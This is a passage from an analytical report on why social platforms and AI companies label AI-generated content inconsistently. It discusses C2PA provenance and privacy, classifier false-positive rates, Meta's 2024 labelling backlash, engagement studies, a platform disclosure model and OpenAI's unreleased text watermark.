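Security is a better reason to ignore unsigned metadata, since anyone can edit it with free software. Young and colleagues describe someone changing the date on a real photo to pass off an old disaster as a new one, and they urge platforms to distinguish signed information from unsigned. Someone could also add the AI term to a genuine photo to discredit it. But ignoring the field doesn't stop people from hiding their use of AI, because they can delete a manifest just as easily. A platform worried about forged tags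 could use more cautious wording for unsigned data.

Meta, a member of the C2PA steering committee, could also have avoided the mismatch by using the C2PA standard. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported in March that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to anything made on meta.ai. LinkedIn would therefore have needed to read a second format to recognise Meta's output. By September, TikTok was labelling Meta's output, so either TikTok had begun to read the field or Meta had changed how it marked its output.

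### What a credential can give away

The privacy case for deleting metadata also applies to Content Credentials, which can hold a name as well as a place and time. In July 2026, the human rights group WITNESS published a study of this danger, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. The study sets out seven scenarios and was reviewed by about thirty experts, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026). The group supports provenance technology but wants safeguards built in before it spreads further.

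*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a scenario about a documentary filmmaker whose distributors require software that supports C2PA. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it, and by default the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off in an advanced settings panel, but she has never opened it. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition, then tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

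Provenance data can put people at risk even if it doesn't name them. WITNESS describes how a government could collect the stored manifests of an activist photographer's published work and use the times, places and device identifiers to map her movements, even if no single file was sensitive. People who check a file's credentials may also leave a record of what they looked at. A government could also require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials, without any change to the standard.

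*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes hiding information about the user in AI-generated content itself, so that investigators could trace the content after misuse. It proposes this partly because people can strip C2PA metadata and platforms may lose it when they re-encode files. With such a system, deleting the metadata would no longer protect the user from being identified.

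C2PA replies that the standard doesn't require anyone to reveal personal information. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* lists anonymous signing, pseudonymous signing and redaction among the available protections. Redaction removes particular assertions from a manifest, and a new manifest records the removal. C2PA also advises software makers to tell creators about the trade-offs of storing manifests in online repositories.

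This answers the charge that C2PA forces people to identify themselves. But the filmmaker also had a way to stay anonymous. Her software's default setting exposed her, and she couldn't redact a field she didn't know about. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, also imagines platforms soon giving priority to media with a verified origin. A photographer who withheld credentials for safety might then reach fewer people.

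For a platform, though, the privacy objection is mainly about what stays in the file. It is a poor reason to leave a post unlabeled, because a platform like Instagram can read a manifest, label the post and then delete the manifest. The fact that ChatGPT made a picture doesn't identify the person who asked for it. Passing on a stranger's full manifest is riskier, because the platform would have to decide which assertions are safe to publish, so privacy is a good reason to delete some metadata. TikTok writes its own AI label into downloads, which suggests a compromise where the next platform can learn that AI made the file without receiving the full original record.

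### Does cost explain the gap?

If cost were the main obstacle, the richest companies should have adopted the tools first, and to some extent they did. In Gao and colleagues' survey of 40 platforms, the few that described reading embedded signals included most of the largest platforms. Much of the work costs about the same whether a platform has a million users or a billion, so a small company pays far more per user. It may also have no engineer to spare for a standard that changes every year. Cost may well be a serious obstacle for small companies, although there is little direct evidence either way.

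Among the big platforms, the richer ones don't always do better. Pinterest has a small fraction of Meta's revenue, yet it did far better than Instagram in Indicator's March audit, so Meta must have had the money to do what Pinterest did.

If cost explained the failure to adopt these tools, platforms should also have taken the less expensive steps first. Instagram did start with the simpler metadata field, but LinkedIn did not. According to Adobe's Andy Parsons, many platforms read C2PA data without always showing it to users. A platform that already reads the data only has to add a label. Designing a good one takes work, but these companies already had AI labels in their apps.

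Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and only need the will to prioritize it. IPTC has an interest in saying this because it promotes one of the standards in question. "Tomorrow" is also an exaggeration. A company could perhaps add a basic metadata check in days, but trust-list upkeep, re-signing and labels that work in every app would take longer. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok had told Indicator that labelling would improve over time.

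Meta's automatic labelling improved. According to the Oversight Board's March ruling, Meta could automatically label only still images, and video and audio needed a declaration from the person posting. By September, Instagram was automatically labelling most of the videos in Rijsbosch and colleagues' test. So the companies were right that the work was unfinished, and at least some of it took time.

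But the speed of that change also supports Quinn. Meta had publicly promised in February 2024 to help people recognise photorealistic AI content, and more than two years later it still relied on users to declare AI video. It then closed much of the gap in about six months. A change in priorities seems more likely to explain this than an unusually hard technical problem that happened to be solved in 2026, since Content Credentials for video already existed and The Washington Post had confirmed them in its test file in October 2025.

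Meta's reply to the Oversight Board's recommendations shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company is studying feasibility because of a real difficulty or to postpone a decision without refusing. Mansour, the Board's co-chair, writes in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta called three of the recommendations partly implemented and said it was exploring stronger credentials and detection tools. Meta was still assessing whether two others were feasible, including more frequent use of the "High Risk" labels. It has been assessing some of the Board's earlier recommendations in this way for more than two years.

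Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, asked platforms to identify any genuine technical obstacles so that others could help solve them. She warned against using "complexity as a shield for inaction". In the statements Indicator published, the platforms named no such obstacle. Cost probably explains some of the delay, particularly for re-signing files and labels that need human review. It is a weak explanation for why very large companies failed to read a text field or display a result they already had. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-founded a deepfake detection company, told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

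## How much do wrong labels deter platforms?

A platform that puts an AI label on a real photo can embarrass the person who took it, and on a large platform even rare mistakes add up. Suppose a platform receives 100 million uploads a day and runs a classifier on all of them, and the classifier catches 90% of AI-made content but wrongly flags 1% of human-made posts.

If 10% of the uploads are AI-made, the classifier correctly flags 9 million posts a day and wrongly flags 900,000. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that really are AI-made, is about 91%. If only 1% of the uploads are AI-made, it correctly flags 900,000 posts and wrongly flags 990,000. Precision drops to about 48%, so more than half of the labels are wrong, even though the classifier hasn't changed. If *p* is the share of uploads that are AI-made, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* its false-positive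 rate, then

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}.$$

If 1% of uploads are AI-made and this classifier catches 90% of them, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 11,000 to reach 99% precision. At that rate, it would mislabel about 9,000 human posts a day.

The same calculation applies to watermark detectors, but their error rates are lower. At the rates that Gowal and colleagues reported for SynthID, precision would be 91% if 1% of uploads carried the watermark. A platform would probably want a stricter threshold. Signed manifests don't have this problem, because an ordinary photo doesn't acquire a valid OpenAI signature by chance.

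### How accurate are classifiers?

The best public evidence concerns text. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news articles, blog posts, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels. They had four language models write a matching passage for each one, then ran all the passages through three commercial detectors and a free one. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested newer versions of the commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words each, by 99 well-known writers, and on passages by three recent models. The models wrote either from a basic prompt or in the style of one of those writers after reading five samples.

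| Detector | Human text flagged (Jabarian and Imas) | AI text missed (Jabarian and Imas) | Human text flagged (Epoch AI) | Style imitations missed (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1–3% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% | 0% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% | 4% | 18% |

The figures from Jabarian and Imas use a threshold halfway along each detector's scale, and the ranges cover the four models. At that threshold, the free detector, which its developers had trained on the output of a much older model, flagged 95% of the human-written passages.

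In both tests, Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged less human text than the 1% assumed in the invented example, but a detector's error rates depend on the kind of writing it checks. Originality.ai wrongly flagged one human passage in a thousand in the first test and one in 26 in the second. Most of its mistakes in the second test were in fiction, where it flagged 10% of human passages. A platform can't assume that a rate from one test will hold for its own users, few of whom write like published novelists.

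Even if a detector makes no mistakes on 1,992 human passages, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.15%. That would mean about 135,000 wrong labels a day on the 90 million human posts in the first version of the example. Jabarian and Imas recommend that detector users set a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate they will accept, and then adjust the threshold to meet it. They report that Pangram missed about 1% of the AI text from most of the models under a cap of 1 in 10,000, but fewer than 2,000 human passages are too few to confirm a false-positive rate that low.

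A large platform could check how often its classifier wrongly flags human-made posts by running it on a few million posts from before 2020, almost all of which are human-made, and counting the flags. Old posts wouldn't perfectly represent today's writing or phone cameras, but the test would be much larger than any that outsiders can run. Jabarian and Imas want regular published audits of detectors, similar to the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

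Short posts are harder to classify, and many social media posts are under 50 words. On human-written passages of that length, Pangram wrongly flagged about 2% of product reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews as AI-generated, and GPTZero wrongly flagged about 3% of each. Originality.ai rejected some of the passages without scoring them. The samples were small, so these rates are rough.

The cost of each correct flag also depends on how common AI-made posts are. Jabarian and Imas calculate that Pangram costs $0.0017 for each short AI passage it correctly flags, but they count only the fees for checking AI passages. If one post in a hundred were AI-made, a platform would also pay to check the other 99, and each correct flag would cost about $0.17 at the same prices.

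Even a modest effort to avoid detection makes detectors miss more AI text. In Epoch AI's test, they missed at most 1% of the text written with a basic prompt, but 10% to 18% of the style imitations, and about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing. Alexios Mantzarlis, the co-founder of Indicator who ran its March labelling audit, wrote 588 AI samples designed to exploit Pangram's weaknesses, such as rhyme and archaic language. Pangram classified 86% of them as human, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Such misses don't harm innocent writers, but they limit the benefit a platform gets in return for accepting false positives.

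Mantzarlis considers Pangram "a pretty solid tool" for estimating how much of a large collection is AI-made, but told the Reuters Institute he was "extremely worried about it being used in individual cases". Labeling a post is one of those cases, and a tool that is accurate on average can still wrongly flag someone's newsletter.

Much less is public about classifiers for images, video and music, which matter more to Instagram or TikTok than text does. YouTube announced its new detection system in May 2026 without giving an error rate, and X doesn't name its methods. The upload tests can't show how often platforms mislabel human work, because the auditors posted only AI content. The closest available estimate comes from the 500 posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues annotated. Of the 323 that they did not judge to be generated or manipulated, five had an AI label. If all five labels were wrong,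 the error rate would be about 1.5%, but some of the five posts may have been fakes that the annotators missed.

### Forged signals and misleading ones

A platform that relies on provenance signals avoids the classifier's mistakes, but someone can plant a false signal. Unsigned metadata is easy to fake. Forging a manifest is harder because the attacker needs a private key with a certificate that traces back to C2PA's trust list, which usually means stealing one. In Young and colleagues' example, an attacker uses a stolen key to sign an AI image as a camera photo, so the platform would fail to label it and viewers would be falsely reassured.

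Someone who wants to discredit a real photo of police violence could edit it with a Google AI tool, which is easier than forging a watermark. Google adds its SynthID watermark to images that its AI tools edit as well as to those they generate, so even a tiny change would give the photo a genuine watermark. The platform would have no forgery to catch, and a detector would correctly report that a Google AI tool had handled the file. But a label that called the photo AI-generated would mislead viewers.

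An accurate signal can therefore still produce a wrong label. This also happens without malice, and it caused the best-known labelling failure so far.

### "Made with AI"

In February 2024, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta label a wider range of manipulated media. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the company began doing so in May, adding a "Made with AI" label when it detected industry-standard signals in an image or when the person posting disclosed the use of AI.

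Photographers complained within weeks. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled 'Made With AI' When They're Not* (2024) showed a photo of the Galata Tower in Istanbul that Instagram had labeled because the photographer had altered a speck of dust in Photoshop. A follow-up test, PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as 'Made With AI'* (2024), traced such labels to Generative Fill, Adobe's AI editing tool. Instagram applied the label when the tester used Generative Fill to remove a speck, but Photoshop's older repair tools could have produced the same picture without triggering the label.

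Adobe's and Meta's software seems to have worked as designed. Photoshop correctly recorded that a generative tool had changed the file, and Instagram found the record. The mistake was in the wording of Meta's label, which told viewers that AI had made a picture when AI had only removed some dust. The label was also easy to avoid. PetaPixel found that Instagram didn't apply it if the edited picture was copied into a new Photoshop document and saved again.

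Meta first responded that its labels should "reflect the amount of AI used in an image", as The Independent reported. It added that it relied on indicators that other companies put in their files and was working with those companies. In July it replaced "Made with AI" with "AI info". According to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024), this changed only the label's wording, not which images got it. In September, Meta moved the label into the post's menu for content edited rather than generated with AI. This may partly explain why 40% of Instagram's AI labels were out of plain view in August 2026.

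The backlash did deter Meta, but mainly from using clear labels. Meta kept labelling images, with wording so vague that it is hard to call wrong. "AI info" could mean that AI generated the whole scene or that someone used it to remove a speck from the sky. A viewer who wants to know whether a flood really happened learns almost nothing from the label.

Platforms could have avoided much of this by using the metadata better. The metadata standards that generators use can distinguish a wholly generated image from a photo with an AI edit, so a platform can keep its most prominent label for wholly generated images. But it still has to decide how much editing is too much, since someone can also use Generative Fill to add a crowd or remove a weapon. Text raises a similar question. Jabarian and Imas point out that a language model may have written a whole passage, rephrased a non-native speaker's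 draft or only corrected the grammar, and detectors can't yet reliably tell these uses apart.

### The complaints of 2026

In the summer of 2026, YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* summarised a Business Insider report on creators who avoid AI but found AI labels on their work. It named TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Substack. Some creators described the label as a "scarlet letter". Apart from any legal claim a creator might bring, a wrong label can endanger a sponsorship, because some brands forbid AI in work they pay for.

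Wrong labels are more damaging now that audiences are warier of AI. A label that many viewers would have ignored a few years earlier could now look like an accusation. Cobb (2026) reported in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* that many creators were reconsidering their own use of AI after the YouTuber Hank Green made headlines for his.

Instagram drew particular criticism. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) described users whose pictures were labelled "AI Content" after they removed the background in Canva, a design program, while images that really were AI-generated went unlabelled. The site suspected that Meta was reading metadata or traces of processing instead of recognising AI content. If so, this was the same problem as with Photoshop. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* complains that the system catches photographers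 who leave their metadata in place, while people who want to deceive can follow one of the many tutorials on deleting it.

None of these reports gives an error rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged one human post in 100,000 would still anger hundreds of creators a day on a large platform, so even a very accurate system could draw a wave of complaints. Some of the creators may also have used AI without realising it, since editing apps increasingly include it. But Instagram missed most of the auditors' test posts in March and labelled most of them in September, and complaints about its labels grew loud in between. The timing suggests that Meta may have accepted more wrong labels to catch more AI content.

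### Making mistakes cheaper

A platform can reduce the harm of a wrong label without a more accurate detector. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* describes a system, launched in May 2026, that makes labels permanent only when the evidence is strong. If the creator hasn't said whether a video uses AI and YouTube's system detects significant photorealistic AI use, YouTube adds a label, but the creator can change the disclosure afterwards. The label is permanent if the video was made with YouTube's own AI tools or carries C2PA metadata showing that it is fully AI-generated. YouTube says that a label alone does not affect a video's recommendations or its eligibility to earn money, although viewers may still react to the label.

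This would have spared the photographers most of their trouble in 2024. Removing a dust speck wouldn't count as significant AI use, and the creator could correct a mistake without waiting for an appeal. According to PPC Land, creators make the correction through a short questionnaire in YouTube Studio, where they manage their videos. But dishonest creators can use it too. YouTube still requires disclosure of realistic AI content, but *YouTube’s Scarlet Letter*, a commentary on the new labels, raises the question of what will happen when a creator removes a label and YouTube disagrees.

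Making labels removable seems to have made YouTube more willing to apply them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the share of videos with labels rose sharply among those uploaded in the third quarter of 2026, and suggest that the new system may be responsible. They see the design as a possible solution to mislabelling, on which EU law gives platforms no guidance.

Platforms can also use a classifier where it makes the fewest mistakes. Substack, which hosts newsletters, uses Pangram. Newsletters often run to hundreds of words, and at about that length Pangram flagged none of the human passages in Epoch AI's test. Using it on the shorter comments underneath would be riskier. Even so, YPulse lists Substack among the platforms where creators complain of wrong flags.

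Meta's rules of 2 December are meant to prevent disputes as well as settle them. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that Instagram now warns creators before they post if a file contains signals of AI use. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) notes that minor edits don't require a label, so removing a dust speck should no longer lead to one.

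But a mistake under these rules harms the creator more than a wrong label did in 2024. Instagram stops recommending the post until the creator admits to using AI or wins a review, so an honest photographer who didn't use AI has to win the review. Meta concedes that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson expects that wider enforcement could produce more false positives. Instagram had already taken a similar approach to whole accounts in September. Marketing-Interactive reported that Instagram can limit the reach of accounts it believes should carry an "AI-generated profile" label, and that a successful appeal restores their reach. Meta would be unlikely to attach penalties to its detections if wrong labels were its greatest fear.

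### How much do wrong labels explain?

Fear of mistakes is a good reason for caution when a platform has only a classifier to go on. This may often be the case for the content that matters most, such as apparent war footage, where a wrong guess could discredit a genuine recording of an attack. Platforms may have reasonably chosen not to guess about some of the two-thirds of risky deepfakes that went unlabelled. Outsiders can't tell how many, because they can't see what the platforms' detectors found.

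The 2024 backlash might also have made Meta wary of Content Credentials. Instagram was then labelling photos based on Adobe's tags, but by March 2026 IPTC found no sign that it was examining C2PA data. Meta has not linked this to the backlash, and Instagram may have been reading only Adobe's ordinary metadata all along. If Meta did stop reading C2PA data because of the photographers' complaints, the remedy was crude, because Instagram also stopped recognising images that OpenAI and Google had signed as AI-generated. The Oversight Board expressed concern about reports that Meta was applying the C2PA standard inconsistently.

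Fear of false positives explains very little of platforms' failure to label signed files. In the September upload test, 11 of the 17 files carried Content Credentials that the researchers could verify. Those files accounted for 38 of the 59 uploads, and the platforms failed to label 10 of those 38. All were wholly AI-generated, not photographs with minor AI edits, so a label based on the manifest would have been correct every time. Instagram, the platform with the worst history of wrong labels, labelled all 11 of the signed files it received.

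The other platforms' misses don't look like caution either. A cautious platform might ignore every manifest, or accept only those from companies it trusts. X could have been doing the latter, since it labelled the signed files from Google, OpenAI, Runway and its own Grok but none from Adobe or CapCut. TikTok's results are harder to explain this way, because it labelled Adobe's video but missed Adobe's image, although both carried valid credentials. That suggests gaps in its software more than a worry about wrong labels.

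## Do platforms and AI companies lose business by labelling?

Even a correct label can cost a platform money. If viewers lose interest when they learn that AI made a post, the creator gets less attention and the platform may sell fewer ads. AI companies worry that customers who want to hide their use of AI may switch to a generator that doesn't mark its output.

### Do labels put viewers off?

The largest study of this, *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024), compared TikTok posts from before and after the platform began requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content. The study also included online experiments, and the version published in 2026 has eight, all preregistered. According to the Science Says newsletter's summary, *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, the TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts that disclosed AI use got 7% to 8% fewer likes,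 and their combined engagement was about 7% lower.

TikTok creators mostly choose which posts to disclose, so the disclosed posts may have been weaker to begin with. The experiments help with this problem because the researchers decided who saw a disclosure. Participants thought creators who used AI had put in 15.6% less effort, and felt 14.5% less connected to them. Carney and colleagues conclude that the label weakens the one-sided bond followers feel with a creator, and that neither doubts about quality nor a general dislike of AI explains the result. The effect disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that seemed to take some skill, such as Photoshop's neural filters.

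If that explanation is right, a label should hurt most when followers feel they know the creator. Followers probably felt little connection to the automated TikTok accounts that AI Forensics tracked, so 7% may be too high for those accounts.

A study from Copenhagen Business School found much larger effects. For *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (2026), Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer showed Instagram profiles to 325 people in one experiment and 371 in another. The labels described the pictures as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, the school's own account of the study, gives the drop in emotional engagement compared with the human-created label:

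| Type of post | Labelled AI-enhanced | Labelled AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as an influencer's sunset | 24 percentage points | 46 percentage points |
| Factual, such as a product explanation | 13 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

Showing the label only after people had seen the post reduced the drop by about 13 points for AI-enhanced pictures, but made no difference for AI-generated ones. These figures measure what people reported feeling when researchers showed them a label. Someone scrolling through TikTok may not notice the label, so the 7% drop in real likes, comments and shares is a better guide to what a platform could lose.

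Some experiments found no significant loss of engagement. *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, a review by the communications agency Sherlock Comms, describes a 2025 study in which labels helped 911 participants recognise AI content without significantly changing how likely they were to like, comment on or share it. The study tested ten label designs, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a later experiment on AI labels.

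Labelling might even increase engagement. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes an experiment in which Chen, Wang and Hao showed 479 people on a Chinese survey site a screenshot of a TikTok product video. Those who saw an AI disclosure were more willing to engage with the video, although they rated its quality lower. Curiosity might explain this, in which case the effect would probably fade as AI videos became familiar.

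Labels can affect readers' interest in a subject as well as in a post. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of UK adults. An AI label made readers less likely to think a text was accurate and less interested in the policy it described.

Overall, labels probably reduce engagement somewhat, especially for personal or emotional posts. But these studies measured what happened to the labelled post, and a platform also earns money from whatever its users watch next.

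### A post's loss and the platform's loss

Suppose AI posts on a platform get one billion views a month and the platform earns $5 per thousand views, or $5 million. If labels reduce those views by 7%, the platform appears to lose $350,000. But most people who skip a video go on to the next one. If 80% of the lost viewing moves to other posts that earn the same rate, the platform loses only $70,000, or 1.4% of what it earned from AI posts. In general, the loss is

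$$L=\frac{V}{1000}\,m\,d\,(1-s),$$

where *V* is the number of views, *m* the revenue per thousand, *d* the share of views lost and *s* the share of those that moves to other posts. If labels annoyed people so much that they closed the app, *s* would be close to zero or even negative. If they helped people find posts they liked better, the platform could gain. The 7% in this example is also an assumption, since Carney and colleagues measured likes, comments and shares, and people can watch a video to the end without doing any of these.

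The creators of the AI posts would lose the full 7%, because the views that stay on the platform go to other creators. They therefore have a much stronger reason than the platform to avoid labels, and Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the drop in engagement could discourage them from disclosing. A platform might still worry about creators' losses if they might take their work elsewhere.

Data from a Chinese video platform with more than 400 million daily users suggest that a lot of viewing shifts away from AI videos. *Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the platform's Local Life channel, where about 35% of active creators had adopted the platform's own AI video tool and AI videos made up about 30% of the content. In 47,288 matched pairs of viewings of AI and human-made videos, people were 7.6 percentage points less likely to watch the AI video beyond a minimum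 time. Yet as the supply of AI videos grew over a year, the share of views that passed the minimum stayed about the same, because the recommendation algorithm showed new AI videos to fewer people.

Shi and colleagues did not test labels, and some of them work for Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. They measured how much of each video people watched, which could hold steady even if people spent less time in the app. Still, the platform kept its audience's attention while individual AI videos did worse. If labels had the same effect, the platform would avoid most of the business losses from labelling.

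A large platform could measure how much business it loses by labelling AI content by hiding the labels from a random group of users and comparing how long those users and everyone else stay on the platform. No large platform seems to have published such a test.

### When would a platform want creators to disclose?

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a platform that takes a share *r* of what each post earns. The platform first decides whether to require creators to disclose AI use and, if it does, sets a penalty *p* for those it catches hiding AI use. Creators then choose how to make their posts, and viewers respond.

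A human-made post costs *c* to make and earns 1. A post made with AI costs only *δc*, where *δ* is between 0 and 1, and has quality *v*, which may be lower or higher than 1. Viewers value a post with an AI label at a fraction *f* of its quality. This fraction differs between creators, so a diarist's audience might have a low *f* and a special-effects artist's audience a high one. The platform's detector is right with probability *β*. If it exposes a creator who hid AI use, viewers multiply the post's value by a further fraction *k*, because they feel deceived. Under a disclosure rule, a creator compares three profits:

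$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Human-made:}\quad & (1-r)-c\\
\text{AI, disclosed:}\quad & (1-r)fv-\delta c\\
\text{AI, hidden:}\quad & (1-r)\big[\beta(fkv-p)+(1-\beta)v\big]-\delta c
\end{aligned}$$

Without the rule, the platform still labels the AI posts it detects, but there is no penalty and no loss of trust. A creator who uses AI then makes (1−*r*)[*βfv* + (1−*β*)*v*] − *δc*.

This example uses the values from Wu and colleagues' figures (*r* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5, *β* = 0.6, *k* = 0.8) and assumes that AI matches human quality at half the cost. A creator with *f* = 0.6 makes a profit of 0.20 from a human-made post, 0.17 from a disclosed AI post and 0.23 from a hidden one, so they use AI and hide it. A penalty of 0.1 reduces the profit from hiding to 0.19, so they go back to making the post themselves.

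A disclosure rule discourages creators from switching to AI just to save money. The platform wants this because it shares the creator's revenue but not the savings. Without the rule, this creator would use AI and make 0.28, but the post would bring in only 0.76 on average, compared with 1 for a human-made post. The creator would be better off because AI is cheap, but the platform's share would shrink.

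The formulas give these averages across all creators, again with AI at half the cost:

| Quality of AI posts (human-made = 1) | Revenue per post without a rule | Revenue per post with a rule | Best penalty | Creators hiding AI use under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | None needed | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.31 | 21% |
| 2.0 | 1.40 | 1.31 | 0 | 77% |

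With these numbers, the rule raises revenue when AI quality is between about 0.64 and 1.36. At a quality of 0.6, nobody uses AI, so there is nothing to disclose. At 1.0, the rule raises revenue by about 5%. At 2.0, AI posts are so good that the platform wants as many as possible, and a label only makes viewers value them less.

The savings from AI must also be moderate. If AI saves creators very little, they use it mainly when it also brings in more revenue, so the platform has little to correct. If it saves them a great deal, most will use it with or without a disclosure rule, and the rule mainly results in more labelled posts.

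Enforcement changes with quality for the same reason. At a quality of 1.0, a small penalty stops all hiding. At 1.5, stopping all hiding would take a penalty of about 0.44, which would push more creators back to human-made posts that earn less. The platform does better with a penalty of 0.31, which leaves some AI use hidden. At 2.0, the platform punishes no one.

Better detection can also reduce the platform's revenue. When quality is 2.0 and there is no disclosure rule, raising the detector's accuracy from 60% to 90% lowers revenue per post from 1.40 to 1.24, even though the detector is free. Wu and colleagues find that a disclosure rule always reduces creators' total profit, even when it benefits the platform.

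These results depend on several assumptions. The model has only one platform, so viewers who dislike hidden AI can't leave for a competitor. Detection is free and its accuracy is fixed, and creators whom the platform wrongly flags can clear their names at no cost. Viewers value an undetected AI post at its full quality and never become suspicious of unlabelled posts. If they did become suspicious, labels would be worth more to the platform. The model also includes no harm from deception, so a convincing fake of a flood counts as a high-quality post.

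The model also treats each post separately, so it counts a viewer who turns away from a labelled post as entirely lost to the platform. In the billion-view example, that assumption would put the loss at $350,000 instead of $70,000. If most viewing moves to other posts, as seems likely, the model overstates how much labels hurt the platform when AI is very good.

Platforms have not relaxed enforcement so far. AI videos became much more convincing during 2026, yet in December Meta started limiting the reach of realistic AI posts whose creators had not disclosed them. Perhaps AI posts are still in the range where disclosure is worthwhile, or perhaps Meta was responding to pressures outside the model, such as regulation. The model is more useful for explaining why platforms might prefer a weak detector than for forecasting what they will do.

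### OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

In an April 2023 OpenAI survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't, and 69% believed that detection technology would lead to false accusations. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes these results from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI also commissioned a survey that month in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to internal documents described by the Journal.

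OpenAI had had a text watermark ready for about a year when the Wall Street Journal published its story in August 2024. One person told the newspaper that releasing the tool was "just a matter of pressing a button". An excerpt of the story on the news site OODA Loop describes staff torn between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users.

The people in the two surveys had different interests. Teachers and readers would benefit from knowing whether ChatGPT wrote an essay, but the people using it to write essays would be worse off, and they were OpenAI's customers. If the 30% had cut their use by a third, and they used ChatGPT as much as everyone else, total use would have fallen by about 10%. People often don't do what they say they will in surveys, but a company competing for users would find it hard to ignore a possible loss of that size.

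Willison argues that a watermark might make sense if ChatGPT were the only tool of its kind, but a determined cheat could use another company's model. If OpenAI added a watermark, it would lose customers without stopping much cheating.

After the Journal's story, OpenAI gave other reasons in an update to its earlier blog post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The update also confirmed that the watermark existed, as The Decoder (2024) reported. OpenAI wrote that the method was highly accurate and could withstand some paraphrasing, but that a user could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. OpenAI also worried about the number of false positives in large volumes of text, and about stigmatising non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. It had put images, audio and video first because it thought they posed greater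 risks than text.

These concerns are reasonable. The concern about non-native speakers would apply even if the detector never made a mistake, because revealing that they had used ChatGPT would cause the harm. The evasion argument is weaker, since many students who copy an essay would not bother to disguise it. The company didn't mention losing customers in its statement, although it had asked its users about that.

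Outsiders can't tell which reason decided the matter. But the survey's condition no longer holds in the same way, because Anthropic and other major providers have now committed to marking text to comply with EU law. OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in October 2026, but only in the EU. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it can't yet reliably limit it to one region.

### Platforms that own generators

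Google, Meta, TikTok's owner ByteDance and X's sister company xAI all run generators, so labels could hurt them in two ways. A labelled post may get less attention, and creators who notice this may stop using the company's generator. The company may also have invested heavily in AI content to get more posts. On the channel that Shi and colleagues studied, creators who adopted the AI tool uploaded more videos, which gave the platform more to recommend. Viewers liked each AI video less, but these creators got about the same total engagement as matched creators who didn't use the tool.

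By September 2026, these companies were labelling their own generators' output more reliably than other companies' output, although the most obvious prediction is that they would avoid labelling their own.

A creator who wants to avoid a label on TikTok would therefore do better to make an image with ChatGPT than with CapCut, ByteDance's editing app. That is bad for ByteDance, which would gain more from labelling its competitors' output at least as reliably as its own. The pattern looks more like unfinished technical work than a plan to protect a generator. A company can most easily recognise files from its own generator, because it controls both the signal and the software that reads it.

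Commercial interest may have more influence on where platforms put their labels. Wessel, who co-wrote the Copenhagen study, says that many platforms deliberately make AI labels easy to miss while still meeting transparency requirements. He says Meta's own figures show that only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels.

That figure doesn't show how many people saw a label, because someone can read "AI info" without tapping it. The photographers' complaints of 2024 also gave Meta another reason to make its labels less prominent. Owning a generator doesn't always lead a company to hide its labels, since X and TikTok put theirs in plain view. As Sørensen notes, YouTube announced in May 2026 that it would put labels directly below ordinary videos and over the picture in Shorts.

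A platform can label AI posts and still recommend them as often as before. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that platforms reward whatever attracts attention, however it was made. Spotify has made a promise similar to YouTube's not to rank a track lower because its creator responsibly disclosed using AI. These promises make disclosure less risky for creators, and they also let AI content keep its place in recommendations unless audiences lose interest on their own.

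### Why Deezer looks for AI music

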